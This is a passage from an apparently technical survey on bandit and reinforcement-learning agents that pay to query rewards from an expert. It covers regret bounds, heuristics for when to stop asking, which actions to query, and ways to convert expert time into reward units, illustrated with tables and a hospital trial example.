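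Schur and colleagues also give bounds for a problem whose gaps stay fixed as the horizon grows. Each inferior arm contributes (Δ + c)/Δ², where Δ is its gap and c its query cost. The best arm contributes its own query cost divided by the square of the smallest gap, because the agent has to confirm that it is the best. For any method that does reasonably well on every problem, the cost-inclusive regret eventually grows at least as fast as

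2σ² × (sum of these contributions) × ln T,

where σ² is the variance of a single reward.

For two treatments with a gap of ten points, a charge of 0.1 and rewards about as variable as a coin toss, the contributions are 20 and 10, and the formula comes to 15 ln T. Each tenfold increase in the number of patients then adds about 35 recoveries to the total but multiplies the worst-case bound by 4.6. The two results are consistent because the gap in the worst case shrinks as T grows. With a gap of (c/T)^(1/3), the term c/Δ² equals c^(1/3)T^(2/3). Baudry and colleagues designed methods that achieve both rates, up to logarithmic factors, without being told in advance which kind of problem it is.

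The table uses Wei and colleagues' simulations with six language models to show how far regret can depart from 1/√B under a budget B. The "predicted" columns show what the regret would have been if it had fallen exactly as 1/√B from its value at B = 1,000.

| Budget | All six answers evaluated: regret | Predicted | One answer evaluated: regret | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | – | 3,583 | – |
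| 5,000 | 214 | 301 | 2,296 | 1,602 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 150 | 1,568 | 801 |

Regret fell faster than predicted when each query covered all six models, and much more slowly than predicted when it covered only the model that had answered. An engineer who used the formula to calculate an implied price would get one that was too high in one case and too low in the other.

In the harder version, the choice of queries mattered more than the size of the budget. Wei and colleagues let the agent look back over past prompts and evaluate the most informative one. With 10,000 evaluations, this method had a regret of 1,839, while a method that could evaluate only the current prompt had a regret of 2,091 with 20,000 evaluations. When each query covered all six models, looking back made little difference.

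Zhang and colleagues found an even larger effect for agents that learn from a fixed record of past actions. The part of their bound that depends only on the record is the same for every budget, so it doesn't affect how many labels are worth buying.

The method labels rewards that are uncertain and lie on the way to states the agent currently values. In a small test problem with 48 states and 4,096 recorded steps, it needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the return obtainable with every reward labelled, while random selection needed 132. In a large maze, it reached the same level after labelling 0.15% of the recorded states, compared with 2.88% for random selection.

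## How the size of the cost changes what the agent asks

Schulze and Evans distinguish three regimes: the agent always asks when the query cost is close to zero, never asks when it is very high, and asks selectively in between. In the middle regime, a higher cost changes which rewards are worth querying as well as how many.

### Where the regimes begin and end

The formula from the regret bounds, B* = (aT/2c)^(2/3), shows roughly where the three regimes fall. B* is the number of queries that minimises the sum of the query charges and the worst-case loss aT/√B. The table uses T = 10,000 rounds and a = 1.

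| Query cost c | Queries B* | Share of rounds | Charges cB* | Charges plus lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10,000 | 100% | 50 | 150 |
| 1/8 | 1,170 | 12% | 146 | 439 |
| 1 | 292 | 3% | 292 | 877 |
| 8 | 73 | 0.7% | 585 | 1,754 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 5,000 | 15,000 |

Below a cost of about 0.005, the formula gives more queries than there are rounds, so the agent should always ask. Above about 5,000, it gives less than one query. That upper threshold is too high, though, because an agent that never asks can lose at most 10,000 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the formula's total exceeds that once the cost passes about 1,500.

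The number of queries depends only on the ratio of the run length T to the per-query cost c. Making the run eight times as long therefore changes the number of queries as much as cutting the cost to one eighth, and a cost too high to justify any queries in a short run may matter little in a long one.

In the middle regime, raising the per-query cost eightfold cuts the number of queries to a quarter, so total charges double. With the earlier curve, W(B) = 20√B, a higher per-query cost reduced total charges. The results differ because additional queries lose value faster in the middle regime. The slope of the worst-case loss falls as 1/B^(3/2), compared with 1/√B for the earlier curve, so the agent gives up a smaller share of its queries when the cost rises.

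In practice, an agent can stop asking much more abruptly as the cost rises. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) tested a related problem in which a program pays for an expert's answer to the question at hand, rather than for a reward. The program asked in 96% of rounds at a fee of 0.17 and in 79.4% at 0.51, but in only 9.7% at 0.85. At 8.52 it asked in one round in a thousand. Under the two-thirds power, the rate would fall by less than a third between 0.51 and 0.85, but it fell eightfold. Part of this drop may come from tuning, because the program had different settings for each fee.

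An agent can also end up in the wrong regime because of how it explores. Many standard methods optimistically assume that an uncertain action is good until experience shows otherwise. Schulze and Evans point out that such an agent plans as if it already knew the rewards, so it sees no benefit in querying them. Any positive cost therefore makes it switch from always asking to never asking. Thompson sampling, which draws one possible world from the agent's belief and acts as if it were true, fails for the same reason.

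Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, illustrate the failure with a corridor that has a small coin near the agent and a large coin at the far end. The agent can see a coin's value only if it first pushes a button, which has a cost. An optimistic agent values both coins equally, so it takes the nearer one without pushing the button, learns nothing, and repeats this forever. They fix this by regularly making the agent take whichever action it has tried least, including pushing the button. This ensures that the agent learns, but the test for when to explore does not depend on the size of the cost.

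### The price of a wrong charge

Estimates of the value of an expert's time in units of reward are rarely exact, so it matters how much harm an error does. Suppose the true cost of a query is 1, but the agent plans with a different number.

| Cost the agent uses | Queries | Total at the true cost of 1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,357 | 1,629 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 464 | 928 | 6% |
| 1 | 292 | 877 | – |
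| 2 | 184 | 921 | 5% |
| 10 | 63 | 1,323 | 51% |

The percentages are the same for any true cost, as long as the agent stays in the middle regime. If the agent uses k times the true cost, the total rises by a factor of (k^(−2/3) + 2k^(1/3))/3.

Misjudging the cost per query by a factor of two does little harm, because doubling the estimate reduces the number of queries by only 37%, and the total of fees and lost reward changes slowly near its minimum. Larger errors are more serious, and guessing too low is worse than guessing too high. An agent that uses a tenth of the true cost pays full price for over a thousand unnecessary queries. One that uses ten times the true cost makes about a fifth as many queries as it should, which roughly doubles its lost reward but saves most of the fees.

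### Asking first, then stopping for good

In a plain bandit, the best plan, whatever the cost, is to query every round up to some point and never again, so the cost affects only how long the agent keeps querying. Krueger and colleagues argue that an agent that skips a query enters the next round with the same information and one fewer round in which to use it, so a query that wasn't worth its cost before can't be worth it now.

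Schur and colleagues prove a general version that covers randomised plans and actions with different query costs. For any plan, they construct another that asks first, then commits to a single action, and has the same expected total on every bandit problem.

1. The agent simulates the original plan round by round.
2. When the plan calls for a query, the agent takes that action in reality, pays for the result and feeds it back into the simulation.
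3. When the plan calls for an action without a query, the agent only writes the action down. It can carry on with the simulation, since the original plan would have learned nothing in that round either.
4. At the end of the simulation, the agent picks one of the written-down actions at random and uses it for all the remaining rounds.

If the list has 800 actions, an agent that picks one at random and uses it 800 times has the same expected reward as one that uses each action once, and it makes the same queries, only earlier. It can usually do better by waiting for all the query results and then committing to the action that looks best. A hospital that spread 200 evaluations over 1,000 patients would have to treat many of the early patients based on little evidence, which it could avoid by doing the evaluations first.

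Efroni and colleagues used a similar rearrangement to prove the matching result for a budget, where the agent can stop asking after B rounds. When each query has a charge instead, the stopping point depends on what the agent sees. One trial might stop after 50 evaluations because a treatment is clearly ahead, while another with the same cost per evaluation continues to 400.

The result for charges, like the one for budgets, can fail when patients differ or cure rates change over time. Both proofs also require that the agent learns nothing from rounds in which it doesn't query, which is usually false in a Markov decision process.

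### How the agent decides to stop

Working out the exact value of another query is usually impractical, so researchers have proposed simpler tests. One, from Tucker and colleagues, builds on the hardest gap described earlier, (c/T)^(1/3), at which a wrong guess loses about as much as the queries needed to avoid it would cost. Once their method allows for a probability δ of error, this gap becomes

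Δ = (8c log(2T/δ)/T)^(1/3).

If the gap is smaller than this threshold, which Tucker and colleagues call the worth-it width, guessing costs less than making enough queries to be sure. For k arms, they replace 2T with 2kT inside the logarithm.

The agent doesn't know the gap, but it can calculate a range of plausible values for each arm's mean reward. Its fallback is the arm whose range has the highest lower limit. The most it could plausibly lose per round by committing to the fallback is the highest upper limit of any arm minus the fallback's lower limit. The agent stops asking once this loss drops below the worth-it width. Until then, it queries either the fallback or the arm that might beat it by the most, whichever it has queried less.

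For two arms, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.5, the width is about 0.10 at a cost of 1/8, 0.21 at a cost of 1 and 0.42 at a cost of 8. Above a cost of about 110, the width exceeds 1, the largest gap possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the method's guarantee gives no reason to ask at all.

A budget leads to a similar threshold. Under Efroni and colleagues' confidence-budget matching rule, the agent queries an action only if its range of plausible values is wider than about √(A/B), ignoring a logarithmic factor, where A is the number of arms and B is the budget. In a bandit, this amounts to reserving an equal share of the budget for each arm. Substituting B* for B makes the threshold proportional to (c/T)^(1/3), like the worth-it width.

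Tucker and colleagues' other test compares the cost with the improvement that one query would bring. Let Φ be an upper limit on the regret per round. The agent asks if

c ≤ (T − t) × (Φ now − Φ after one more query).

With Φ = 1/√n after n queries, T = 10,000 and c = 1, the right-hand side is about 4.9 after 100 queries. It falls below c after about 287 queries, slightly before B* = 292, because each query also uses up a round. The test covers only the next query. This works here because the upper limit shrinks a little with every query, even when the agent's choice stays the same. Looking only one query ahead seemed a mistake earlier because one result seldom changes that choice.

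Krueger and colleagues' mind-changing cost heuristic looks further ahead. The agent estimates m, the number of queries in a row that it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best. It asks if

c × m < α × expected regret from committing now,

where α is a setting that the engineer chooses. In the trial with 60 recoveries against 58 and 800 patients left, their formula for m gives 8, and the expected regret is about 15 recoveries. With α = 0.1, the hospital should continue if an evaluation costs less than about 0.19 recoveries. A hospital that values a recovery at £50,000 has a cost of 0.1 and goes on, while one that values it at £20,000 has a cost of 0.25 and stops. With α = 1, both would go on, so the choice of α can matter as much as the cost.

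### How the stopping tests performed

Krueger and colleagues tested their heuristic on bandits with 10,000 rounds at query costs of 2 and 50. They compared it with a method that estimates the value of several queries at once, and with two methods that ignore the cost. One queries with probability 1/t in round t, or about ten times in total. The other queries until its underlying bandit algorithm has settled on one arm. The heuristic never quite beat the best of its rivals, but performed more consistently across the two costs. On a six-armed bandit at a cost of 2, it also did slightly better than stopping after a fixed number of queries, and was much less sensitive to its setting.

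*Bandits with Costly Reward Observations Supplementary Material* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) covers the widest range of costs, from 0.01 to 100, in runs of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rounds. Each problem had two arms with mean rewards on either side of 0.5, and each result is an average over 20 trials. The worth-it width and a method that fixes its number of queries in advance did better than the mind-changing heuristic at costs of 1 or less, but worse at higher costs.

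The heuristic commits earlier and is more often wrong. An early mistake matters less when the query cost is high, the gap is small or the run is short. In the main experiments, with a query cost of 1, the one-query-ahead test did better than the heuristic when gaps were larger and runs longer, and worse when gaps were smaller and runs shorter. The one-query-ahead test was also at least as good as the worth-it width throughout, and clearly better for small gaps.

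The methods with guarantees may do badly at high costs because their constants are so conservative. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the fixed-number method sets a to about 37 instead of 1. It therefore makes about 3,200 queries instead of 292 at a cost of 1, and it queries every round when the cost is below about 0.18. At a cost of 100, its 150 queries cost about 15,000 in total, although an agent that never asked could lose at most 10,000. Setting a too high has the same effect on the number of queries as setting the cost too low by the same factor.

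Short runs make this problem worse. Schulze and Evans tested two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, with a query cost of 0.5 and at most 40 rounds. When Tucker and colleagues repeated the test with the usual settings, all their own methods did worse than choosing at random. The fixed-number formula gives about 100 queries for a 40-round run, so the agent queries in every round. With much less cautious settings, two of their methods did as well as the best method.

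In this problem, the agent initially estimates each arm's expected reward at 0.5. If it queries an arm and the reward was 1, its estimate for that arm rises to 0.75 and it stays with the arm. If the reward was 0, the estimate falls to 0.25 and the agent switches to the other arm, which it still estimates at 0.5. Its average expected reward therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.625, a gain of 0.125 in each remaining round. If a query costs 0.5, the total gain exceeds the cost when more than four rounds remain. A query in the first of 12 rounds gains 1.375 over the other 11, nearly three times its cost.

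Schulze and Evans's planning algorithm, BAMCP++, asked too rarely in runs of 12 rounds and came close to the best possible result only in runs longer than about 15. The algorithm simulates many possible futures, and a query looks worthwhile only in those where the agent uses the answer well for the rest of the run, which it fails to do in most of them. With 15 rounds, the algorithm still wrongly rated not asking above asking after 100,000 simulations. An older version, BAMCP, almost never asked even with 30 rounds. In the replication, the mind-changing heuristic, which takes far less computation, did well in runs shorter than BAMCP++ needed to do well.

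### Which action to ask about

The cost also affects which arms the agent should query. When queries are nearly free, the agent should test inferior arms sparingly, because the main loss is the reward it gives up by choosing them. When a query costs far more than the gap between the arms, that lost reward hardly matters, and the agent should query whichever arm gives it the most information. Krueger and colleagues note that the problem then becomes identifying the best arm. At moderate costs, the agent has to balance earning reward against gaining information.

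Tucker and colleagues tested an ordinary bandit algorithm that kept querying rewards until one arm's range of plausible values lay entirely above the other's. It did about as badly as an agent that always queries, because it soon favoured the better arm and never collected enough results on the inferior one to settle the question. Querying the less-tested of the two contenders solved that problem. Adding the worth-it width helped further at query costs of 10 or more, where the version without it kept querying to separate arms that were almost equal.

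If actions have different query costs, the agent may be able to learn about an expensive action from a cheaper one that resembles it. Schur and colleagues give each challenger to the current best action a score. It starts from how much better the challenger might plausibly be, and the algorithm multiplies this by

√((u + c)/(g + c)),

where u measures the uncertainty about the challenger and the most promising action, and g is how far the challenger might fall short of the best plausible reward. For a challenger with a real chance of being best, u is larger than g, so the factor is above 1 but shrinks towards 1 as c grows. With u = 0.6 and g = 0.3, it is 1.32 at a cost of 0.1 and only 1.03 at a cost of 5. The agent therefore tends to test the cheaper of two similar challengers. It stops when no score reaches a threshold, which again grows as the cube root of a measure of cost divided by T.

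The paper tested this on 50 actions placed at random in a square, with similar rewards for neighbouring actions, over 2,000 rounds and 30 runs. The query cost was either 1 for every action or varied randomly around an average of 0.5. The paper's two methods had lower totals than the worth-it width and the fixed-number method, including when the number of actions and the horizon changed. In a test with real data from a power plant, each of 16 actions had a random query cost between 1 and 5. Both methods again did better at every horizon, and the one that takes most account of cost did best.

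The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. They assume a single cost, so Schur and colleagues had them treat every action as if it had the highest cost. The worth-it width also doesn't use similarities between actions. The experiments therefore can't separate the benefit of responding to costs from the benefit of using those similarities.

When patients or users differ, the agent has another reason to be selective. Tucker and colleagues adapted the one-query-ahead test to this case by letting Φ depend on the type of case the agent knows least about. A hospital that has evaluated 100 adults and two children would learn little about children from another adult, so it should save its money for the next child. As the cost of a query rises, only more unusual cases pass the test.

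Tucker and colleagues tried this version on records from the front page of Yahoo, which had shown visitors news articles chosen at random. In each of 1,000 rounds, the agent picked one of 20 articles for a visitor, at a query cost of 0.01 or 0.1. It did as well as a model trained on all the data with no query cost. The fixed-number method did worse because it queried more often than necessary. They also tested a version that wasn't given the length of the run. It started with a guess and doubled the guess whenever the run went past it, which didn't hurt performance.

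### States that are not worth asking about

As the Late Fork example showed, some rewards in a Markov decision process are not worth querying, however low the query cost. If one route earns r + x in total and another earns r + y, the shared reward r can't affect which route is better. Krueger and colleagues call the states where such rewards occur "unavoidable" and give the starting position in chess as an example, since it occurs exactly once in every game.

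Schulze and Evans compare Late Fork with Early Fork. In Early Fork, the agent chooses between two routes at the start and then follows a row of states with no further choices. Every reward along a route counts towards that choice, so all of them may be worth querying. An agent that only queried the rewards it was most uncertain about would treat the two tasks alike.

In a 20-episode test on a three-state Late Fork, with a cost of 0.5 per query, BAMCP++ correctly had zero probability of asking at the unavoidable steps and a positive probability at the fork. With more than about 17 episodes, its return was close to the best possible.

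Most states are neither unavoidable nor as important as a fork. Krueger and colleagues proposed querying each action up to

k × E × V/c

times, where E is the number of episodes left, V is the estimated gain per episode from knowing that action's reward, and k is a setting. Suppose that 1,000 episodes remain, k is 1, and V is 0.05 for one action and 0.001 for another. At a cost of 1, the agent queries the first action 50 times and the second once. At a cost of 10, it queries the first five times and doesn't query the second. Raising the cost therefore concentrates the agent's queries on the rewards that matter most to its decisions.

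The timing of queries can change as well. An agent can learn where its actions lead without asking the expert about rewards, and it may not know which states are unavoidable until it has learned this. Krueger and colleagues note that the best plan is sometimes to explore without asking at first, then ask about the rewards that turn out to matter. The rule of asking first and then stopping doesn't allow for this.

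Efroni and colleagues found that an agent can achieve the usual worst-case regret rate without querying every step. Under their rule for decision processes, the agent queries only rewards that are still uncertain relative to the budget. With one query per episode, instead of one per step, its regret grows at the same rate as with full feedback. If the agent knows that most rewards are zero, even fewer queries are enough.

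### Experiments with decision processes

Krueger and colleagues compared query costs of 1 and 10 over 4,096 episodes. They tested a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, a "long-Y" task in which only the last two states are worth querying, and a small grid. One group of methods used the formula above. Another simulated different numbers of queries per action and chose the one that gave the best result.

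The formula did better in the long-Y because it avoided querying in states the agent had to pass through. In the chain, it earned more reward but queried so often that its total after query costs was lower. At the higher cost, an agent that never queried did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues think this was because the task was hard and the agent's initial beliefs were optimistic. They also warn against treating the results as a rigorous comparison of the methods.

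Schulze and Evans kept the query cost at 0.5 and varied the task and its length. They compared BAMCP++ with two simpler learners. One used a version of the mind-changing heuristic, and the other, First-N, queried the reward the first N times it took each action. The table shows average returns minus query charges. In the fork tasks, an agent could earn at most 1 per episode.

| Task | Episodes | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing heuristic | First-N |
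|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fork, size 4 | 30 | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Late Fork, size 5 | 30 | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Late Fork, size 4 | 50 | 45.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Late Fork, size 5 | 50 | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early Fork, size 4 | 30 | 25.9 | 22.8 | 24.5 |
| Early Fork, size 5 | 30 | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early Fork, size 4 | 50 | 41.2 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Early Fork, size 5 | 50 | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |
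| 25 random tasks | – | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |

In the smaller Late Fork with 30 episodes, BAMCP++ fell only 1.8 short of the maximum, so at 0.5 per query it can't have asked more than about 3.6 times per run on average. It lost more in Early Fork, where more rewards are worth knowing.

With 50 episodes, First-N did best in all four fork tasks. It queries indiscriminately, but wasted queries matter less when the agent has longer to use what it learns. Planning was also harder for BAMCP++, because the largest task took 250 steps and the algorithm had no more simulations per step than in the shorter tasks. The tasks suited First-N too, since all rewards were 0 or 1 and the best actions were seldom almost equal. A single value of N would have worked badly if some rewards had been far noisier than others. The mind-changing heuristic came last in most types of task, even though its settings were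 tuned separately for each.

### From simulated rewards to human experts

None of these experiments involved a person answering questions. The computer already had every reward and returned it immediately, at a cost the agent knew in advance. A human expert may answer late, get tired or disagree with colleagues. Random disagreement acts like extra noise in the rewards, so the agent needs more queries. A bias the experts share is worse, because repeating a question doesn't remove it and none of the stopping tests would detect it.

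The costs were also arbitrary. In a task where the agent earns at most 1 per episode, a query cost of 0.5 is half the most the agent can earn in an episode. This value is convenient for a run of 40 rounds, but it doesn't show whether the cost of asking a real doctor or lawyer would fall in the middle regime.

The same number of queries can require different amounts of expert work. In Zhang and colleagues' small test problem, 12 labels were enough, but each label covers a whole state and supplies a reward for every recorded step from it, about 85 steps on average. If an expert had to judge each step separately, as a doctor judges each patient, those 12 labels could require about 1,000 judgements.

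Small problems also reveal little about agents that can guess missing rewards. In most of the tests above, a query about one action taught the agent nothing about the others. A language model can often apply what it learns from one answer to many similar cases. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes a training method that requests correct answers to selected questions and fills in the rest by combining the model's own attempts. *MemReward* (2026) instead predicts missing rewards from similar earlier examples.

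Both studies fix a budget rather than charge per query, so they don't test how an agent would respond to a charge. *MemReward* does give some idea of how much additional labels improve performance. With 70% of the labels, its method reached 99.4% of the performance it had with all of them. An agent charged per query would request the remaining 30% only if the charge were very low. It is unknown whether those labels would add as little if experts did the grading, and *MemReward* leaves expert-graded mathematical proofs to future work.

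## Converting expert time into reward units

In the medical trial, the unit of reward is one recovery, so a query cost of 0.1 means the hospital would give up one recovery to save ten evaluations. Many reward functions are scores an engineer made up, and a cost of 0.1 means little there until someone decides what a point is worth. To set c for a real expert, the engineer needs an exchange rate, the number of reward units that equal one hour or one pound of expert time.

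### The same cost on a different scale

Suppose the engineer rescores the trial so that a recovery earns 10 points instead of 1. If evaluations are free, this changes nothing, because every policy's expected return is ten times as large and the best policy is still the best. But if each evaluation has a charge and the engineer leaves c at 0.1, the agent maximises

10V − 0.1N = 10 × (V − 0.01N).

If an engineer multiplies every reward by ten but leaves the query cost c unchanged, the agent behaves as if an evaluation cost £500 instead of £5,000. Under the worst-case formula for B*, it makes about 4.6 times as many queries. To keep the original behaviour, the engineer has to multiply c by ten as well.

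Adding a constant to every reward does not make any query more worthwhile. If each patient earned an extra 100 points whatever the outcome, every policy's return would rise by the same amount. Schulze and Evans describe a query cost as large or small relative to the agent's expected total return, which is a reasonable guide when a poor policy earns about zero. In general, the relevant comparison is with the difference in return between good and bad policies.

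Training software can unintentionally change the cost of a query relative to the rewards. For example, some programs that learn video games clip every reward to lie between −1 and 1. If one action earns 2 and another earns 10, both earn 1 after clipping, so a query to find out which is better is no longer worth its cost. Clipping can also shrink the query cost itself. If an action earns 1 and the query costs 5, the total of −4 is clipped to −1. The query then appears to cost only 2, the difference between 1 and −1.

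Other programs divide rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation. If the engineer subtracts a fixed charge of 0.5 after this division, the charge equals one unit of the original reward when the standard deviation is 2, but ten units if the standard deviation later grows to 20, although the expert's fee is the same. Subtracting the charge before the division avoids this.

That remedy doesn't work for methods that score a language model's attempts at the same task against each other. These methods often subtract the group's average reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight attempts all succeed and the model queries the expert in one of them. That attempt's reward is 0.875c below the average, and the standard deviation is about 0.33c, so its normalised score is −2.65 whatever the charge c. A charge of a penny then discourages the query as strongly as one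 of £1,000.

Learning rewards from comparisons creates a different problem. An expert says which of two outputs is better, and a program called a reward model finds scores that fit many such choices. A common assumption is that if output A scores d units more than output B, the expert prefers A with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so d = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The scale therefore depends on how consistently the experts choose. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers compare legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers preferred the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.70 units. If less careful judges did so only 58% of the time, the difference for the same documents would be 0.32 units, and a fixed c would be more than twice as large relative to it.

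An engineer can convert a reward model's units into money by using outputs of known value. If a poor memo leads to £12 of extra work and the model scores it three units below a good one, a unit is worth £4. This assumes that a unit is worth the same everywhere on the scale, which comparisons between outputs don't establish.

A longer run makes more queries worthwhile, as in Krueger and colleagues' formula. The cost per query, c, should stay the same, since ten minutes of a doctor's time cost no more in a long trial. It has to change only if the engineer measures the average reward per patient instead of the total. With 1,000 patients, a cost of 0.1 recoveries then becomes 0.0001 recoveries per patient. Often nobody knows how long a system will remain in use. In *Selective Supervision*, Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu (2007) suggest calculating the value of a label from a probability distribution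 over future use.

### Converting through money

Suppose an expert charges £120 an hour and takes ten minutes to answer a query, and one unit of reward is worth £4. Then

c = (£120 × 1/6)/£4 = 5.

An hour of the expert's time equals 30 units of reward. The agent should ask the expert only if it expects the answer to raise later rewards by more than five units, which is equivalent to ten minutes of the expert's time.

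This conversion assumes that the organisation can buy more expert time at the stated price and that money is a fair measure of the reward. The £4 is usually the hardest figure to justify. A shop whose reward is its profit can take the figure from its accounts, but a hospital has to decide how much money a patient's recovery is worth.

Kapoor and colleagues measured the costs of both errors and labels in dollars for a program that sorts voicemail, for instance by whether the caller is personally close to the recipient. They assumed that each wrong classification cost $10 and that each label cost one cent per second of message, since somebody has to listen to it. The value of a label is the expected reduction in the cost of errors, minus the cost of the label. The program can stop requesting labels when none of the remaining ones has a positive value.

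The method was tested on 207 messages that one person had received over eight months. After 20 labels, the total cost on the closeness task averaged about $519 when the program chose messages by value and $635 when it chose them at random. Errors made up nearly all of the total, because the program was right about only 73% of the 185 unlabelled messages. Both methods used the same number of labels, so the result supports choosing messages by value but doesn't show whether the prices would have made the program stop at a sensible point.

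Another way to value a unit of reward is by the work it replaces. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the value of each GDPval task by multiplying the time an expert would need by the median wage in that occupation, and *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses recorded times in the same way. If one unit of reward means one finished task, and a member of the same occupation checks it, the wage cancels out:

c = time to check the work/time to do the work.

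A GDPval task takes about seven hours and a comparison takes over an hour, so c is at least about 0.14 tasks whether the expert earns $20 an hour or $200. But the time a piece of work takes can be a poor measure of its value. A contract clause drafted in ten minutes might prevent an expensive lawsuit.

The price of expert time is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues valued some lawyers' time at $125 an hour and the time of lawyers at two large firms at $1,000. Neither rate was paid, and the large firms' lawyers worked for free through charitable programmes. The project took about 242 hours, with an estimated value of $48,500. The two rates imply that the large firms supplied about 21 hours, which is 9% of the time but 43% of the value. If the engineer plans with $125 when the correct rate is $1,000, the earlier formula for a wrong charge gives a total 67% above the minimum.

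Doctors' hourly rates also vary. Lyu and colleagues' physicians received $24 an hour, while Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, used a rate of $100 an hour for clinicians who wrote criteria for marking notes of medical consultations. *ORCA* (2026) paid $24 an hour to data scientists with five to ten years' experience, and *LexPilot* (2026) paid $15 to legal experts with master's degrees who checked Chinese consultations. The table converts some of these figures into a price per item.

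| Work on one item | Expert time (minutes) | Price per hour | Price per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a legal consultation is complete (*LexPilot*) | 2.3 | $15 | $0.56 |
| Comparing two legal documents (Yang and colleagues) | 1.9 | $125 or $1,000 | $4 or $32 |
| Scoring one legal document against set criteria (Yang and colleagues) | 4.7 | $125 or $1,000 | $10 or $79 |
| Writing criteria for a medical note (Shah and colleagues) | 17.7 | $100 | $29.50 |
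| Translating and verifying simpler data-science code (*ORCA*) | 35 | $24 | $14 |
| Translating and verifying a whole coding project (*ORCA*) | 150 | $24 | $60 |

The times for the legal documents are medians, and the others are averages or estimates. Only the comparisons and scores resemble reward queries. The medical criteria and translated code take longer to produce, but a computer can reuse them to grade many attempts.

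The price per item also depends on which items an engineer counts. Shah and colleagues' clinicians worked 919 hours and produced 3,108 sets of criteria that passed an automatic check, at about $29.50 per set. The final benchmark uses 1,646 sets, and dividing the same total by that number gives about $56 per set.

Some expert time has no obvious price. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) relied on professors, researchers and students who annotated papers alongside their normal work. It estimated the cost from standard German academic pay rates at about €6,300 for roughly 160 hours, or €39 an hour. Students in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) received course credits and took several weeks. Online workers did the job in two days for about £0.41 per example, with three people labelling each one. Counting only cash would treat the students' time as free and ignore the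 delay.

### The shadow price of hours already bought

Now suppose the hospital has bought 100 nonrefundable hours of a doctor's time, enough for 600 ten-minute queries. Each query still uses time that the agent could spend on another, so the right charge is the shadow price, meaning the extra reward the agent could expect if the budget allowed one more query.

The engineer can estimate the shadow price of a query by simulating the task with 600 queries and again with 660. If expected task reward rises from 20,000 to 20,720, the shadow price is 720/60, or 12 units per query. Averaging over 60 queries helps because reward can rise in steps, so a single extra query can look worthless even when a larger block adds reward.

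This conversion avoids putting a price on a recovery, but it assumes that the simulation resembles the real task and that the doctor has no better use for the time. If another department would gain more from those ten minutes, they should be valued at what that department loses. A shadow price also depends on how many hours the hospital bought, so it isn't enough on its own to judge whether that number was sensible.

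Comparing the shadow price with the money cost shows whether the hospital should buy more expert time. At £120 an hour and £4 per unit of reward, a query has a money cost of 5 units and a shadow price of 12. Ten more hours would cost £1,200, or 300 units, and add 720 units of reward, so the hospital should buy more time until the shadow price falls to 5. If lost reward is proportional to 1/√B, this happens at about 1,080 queries, or 179 hours.

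If the shadow price is 1 instead, ten hours add only 60 units, worth £240. The hospital should release those ten hours if it can recover more than £240, perhaps by lending the doctor to another team. If it can recover the full £120 an hour, it should keep only about 34 of its 100 hours. If it can recover nothing and the doctor has no other work, it may as well use all 100.

While the number of expert hours is fixed, the agent should plan with the shadow price rather than the money cost. With 600 queries available and a shadow price of 12, an agent charged 5 per query would try to make about 1,080 queries and run out. If the shadow price were 1, the same charge would lead it to make only about 200 queries and leave unused expert time that the hospital has already paid for.

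An engineer who adds up opportunity costs has to avoid counting any of them twice. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost, in *Active-Learning for Decision-Making*, give the example of a firm that makes an offer to randomly chosen website visitors to see how they respond, which may prevent it from making another offer it already knows is profitable. In the bandit model, the lost profit is part of the regret from choosing a worse action, so it should not be counted again in c. The query cost c should include the cost of asking for a response and of annoying the customer by asking.

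### Asking someone to state the trade-off

A third conversion is to ask the person responsible for the system, for example, how many failures they would accept to save an hour of expert time. If a failure loses 10 units of reward and they would accept three, an hour is worth 30 units. At six queries an hour, c is then 5, the same value as in the £120 example but reached without using money.

The method assumes that people have stable preferences about trading expert time against failures, and they may not. If the engineer asks how much expert time the manager would spend to prevent one failure, a consistent manager would say 20 minutes. An answer of an hour would imply a c of about 1.7. Asking the question in both directions at least shows the range of c.

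The answer also depends on who is asked, since a doctor may give more weight to the hour and a patient to the failure. It may not hold for larger amounts, because someone who would accept three failures to save one hour might not accept 300 failures to save 100 hours.

Asking how much time it is worth spending to prevent one error can help to check a money conversion. Kapoor and colleagues price an error at $10 and time at one cent per second, which implies that it is worth listening to 1,000 seconds of messages, or nearly 17 minutes, to prevent one error. That seems far too long if the error is failing to notice that someone called from a mobile phone, but it could be too short if the error is missing an emergency.

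### Working backwards from a target

The engineer can also choose how often the agent should ask and adjust c, for example by dual ascent, until the agent asks that often. Suppose the target is to query on 5% of actions and c settles at 15 reward units. If each unit is worth £4 and the expert answers six queries an hour, this values the expert's time at £360 an hour, three times the actual fee.

That comparison suggests the hospital should let the agent ask more often, but the same result would be reasonable if a unit of reward were worth only £1.33. Tuning gives the price that the target implies, but somebody still has to decide whether that price is right. The method is most useful when the target has a firm basis, such as the number of hours a doctor has available.

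Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, use a similar search to plan annotation purchases. Their program tries a multiplier on the cost, checks how much the resulting plan would spend, and narrows the range of multipliers by bisection. It keeps the best plan it finds within the budget. Because the budget is an input, the search cannot show whether half as much would have been enough.

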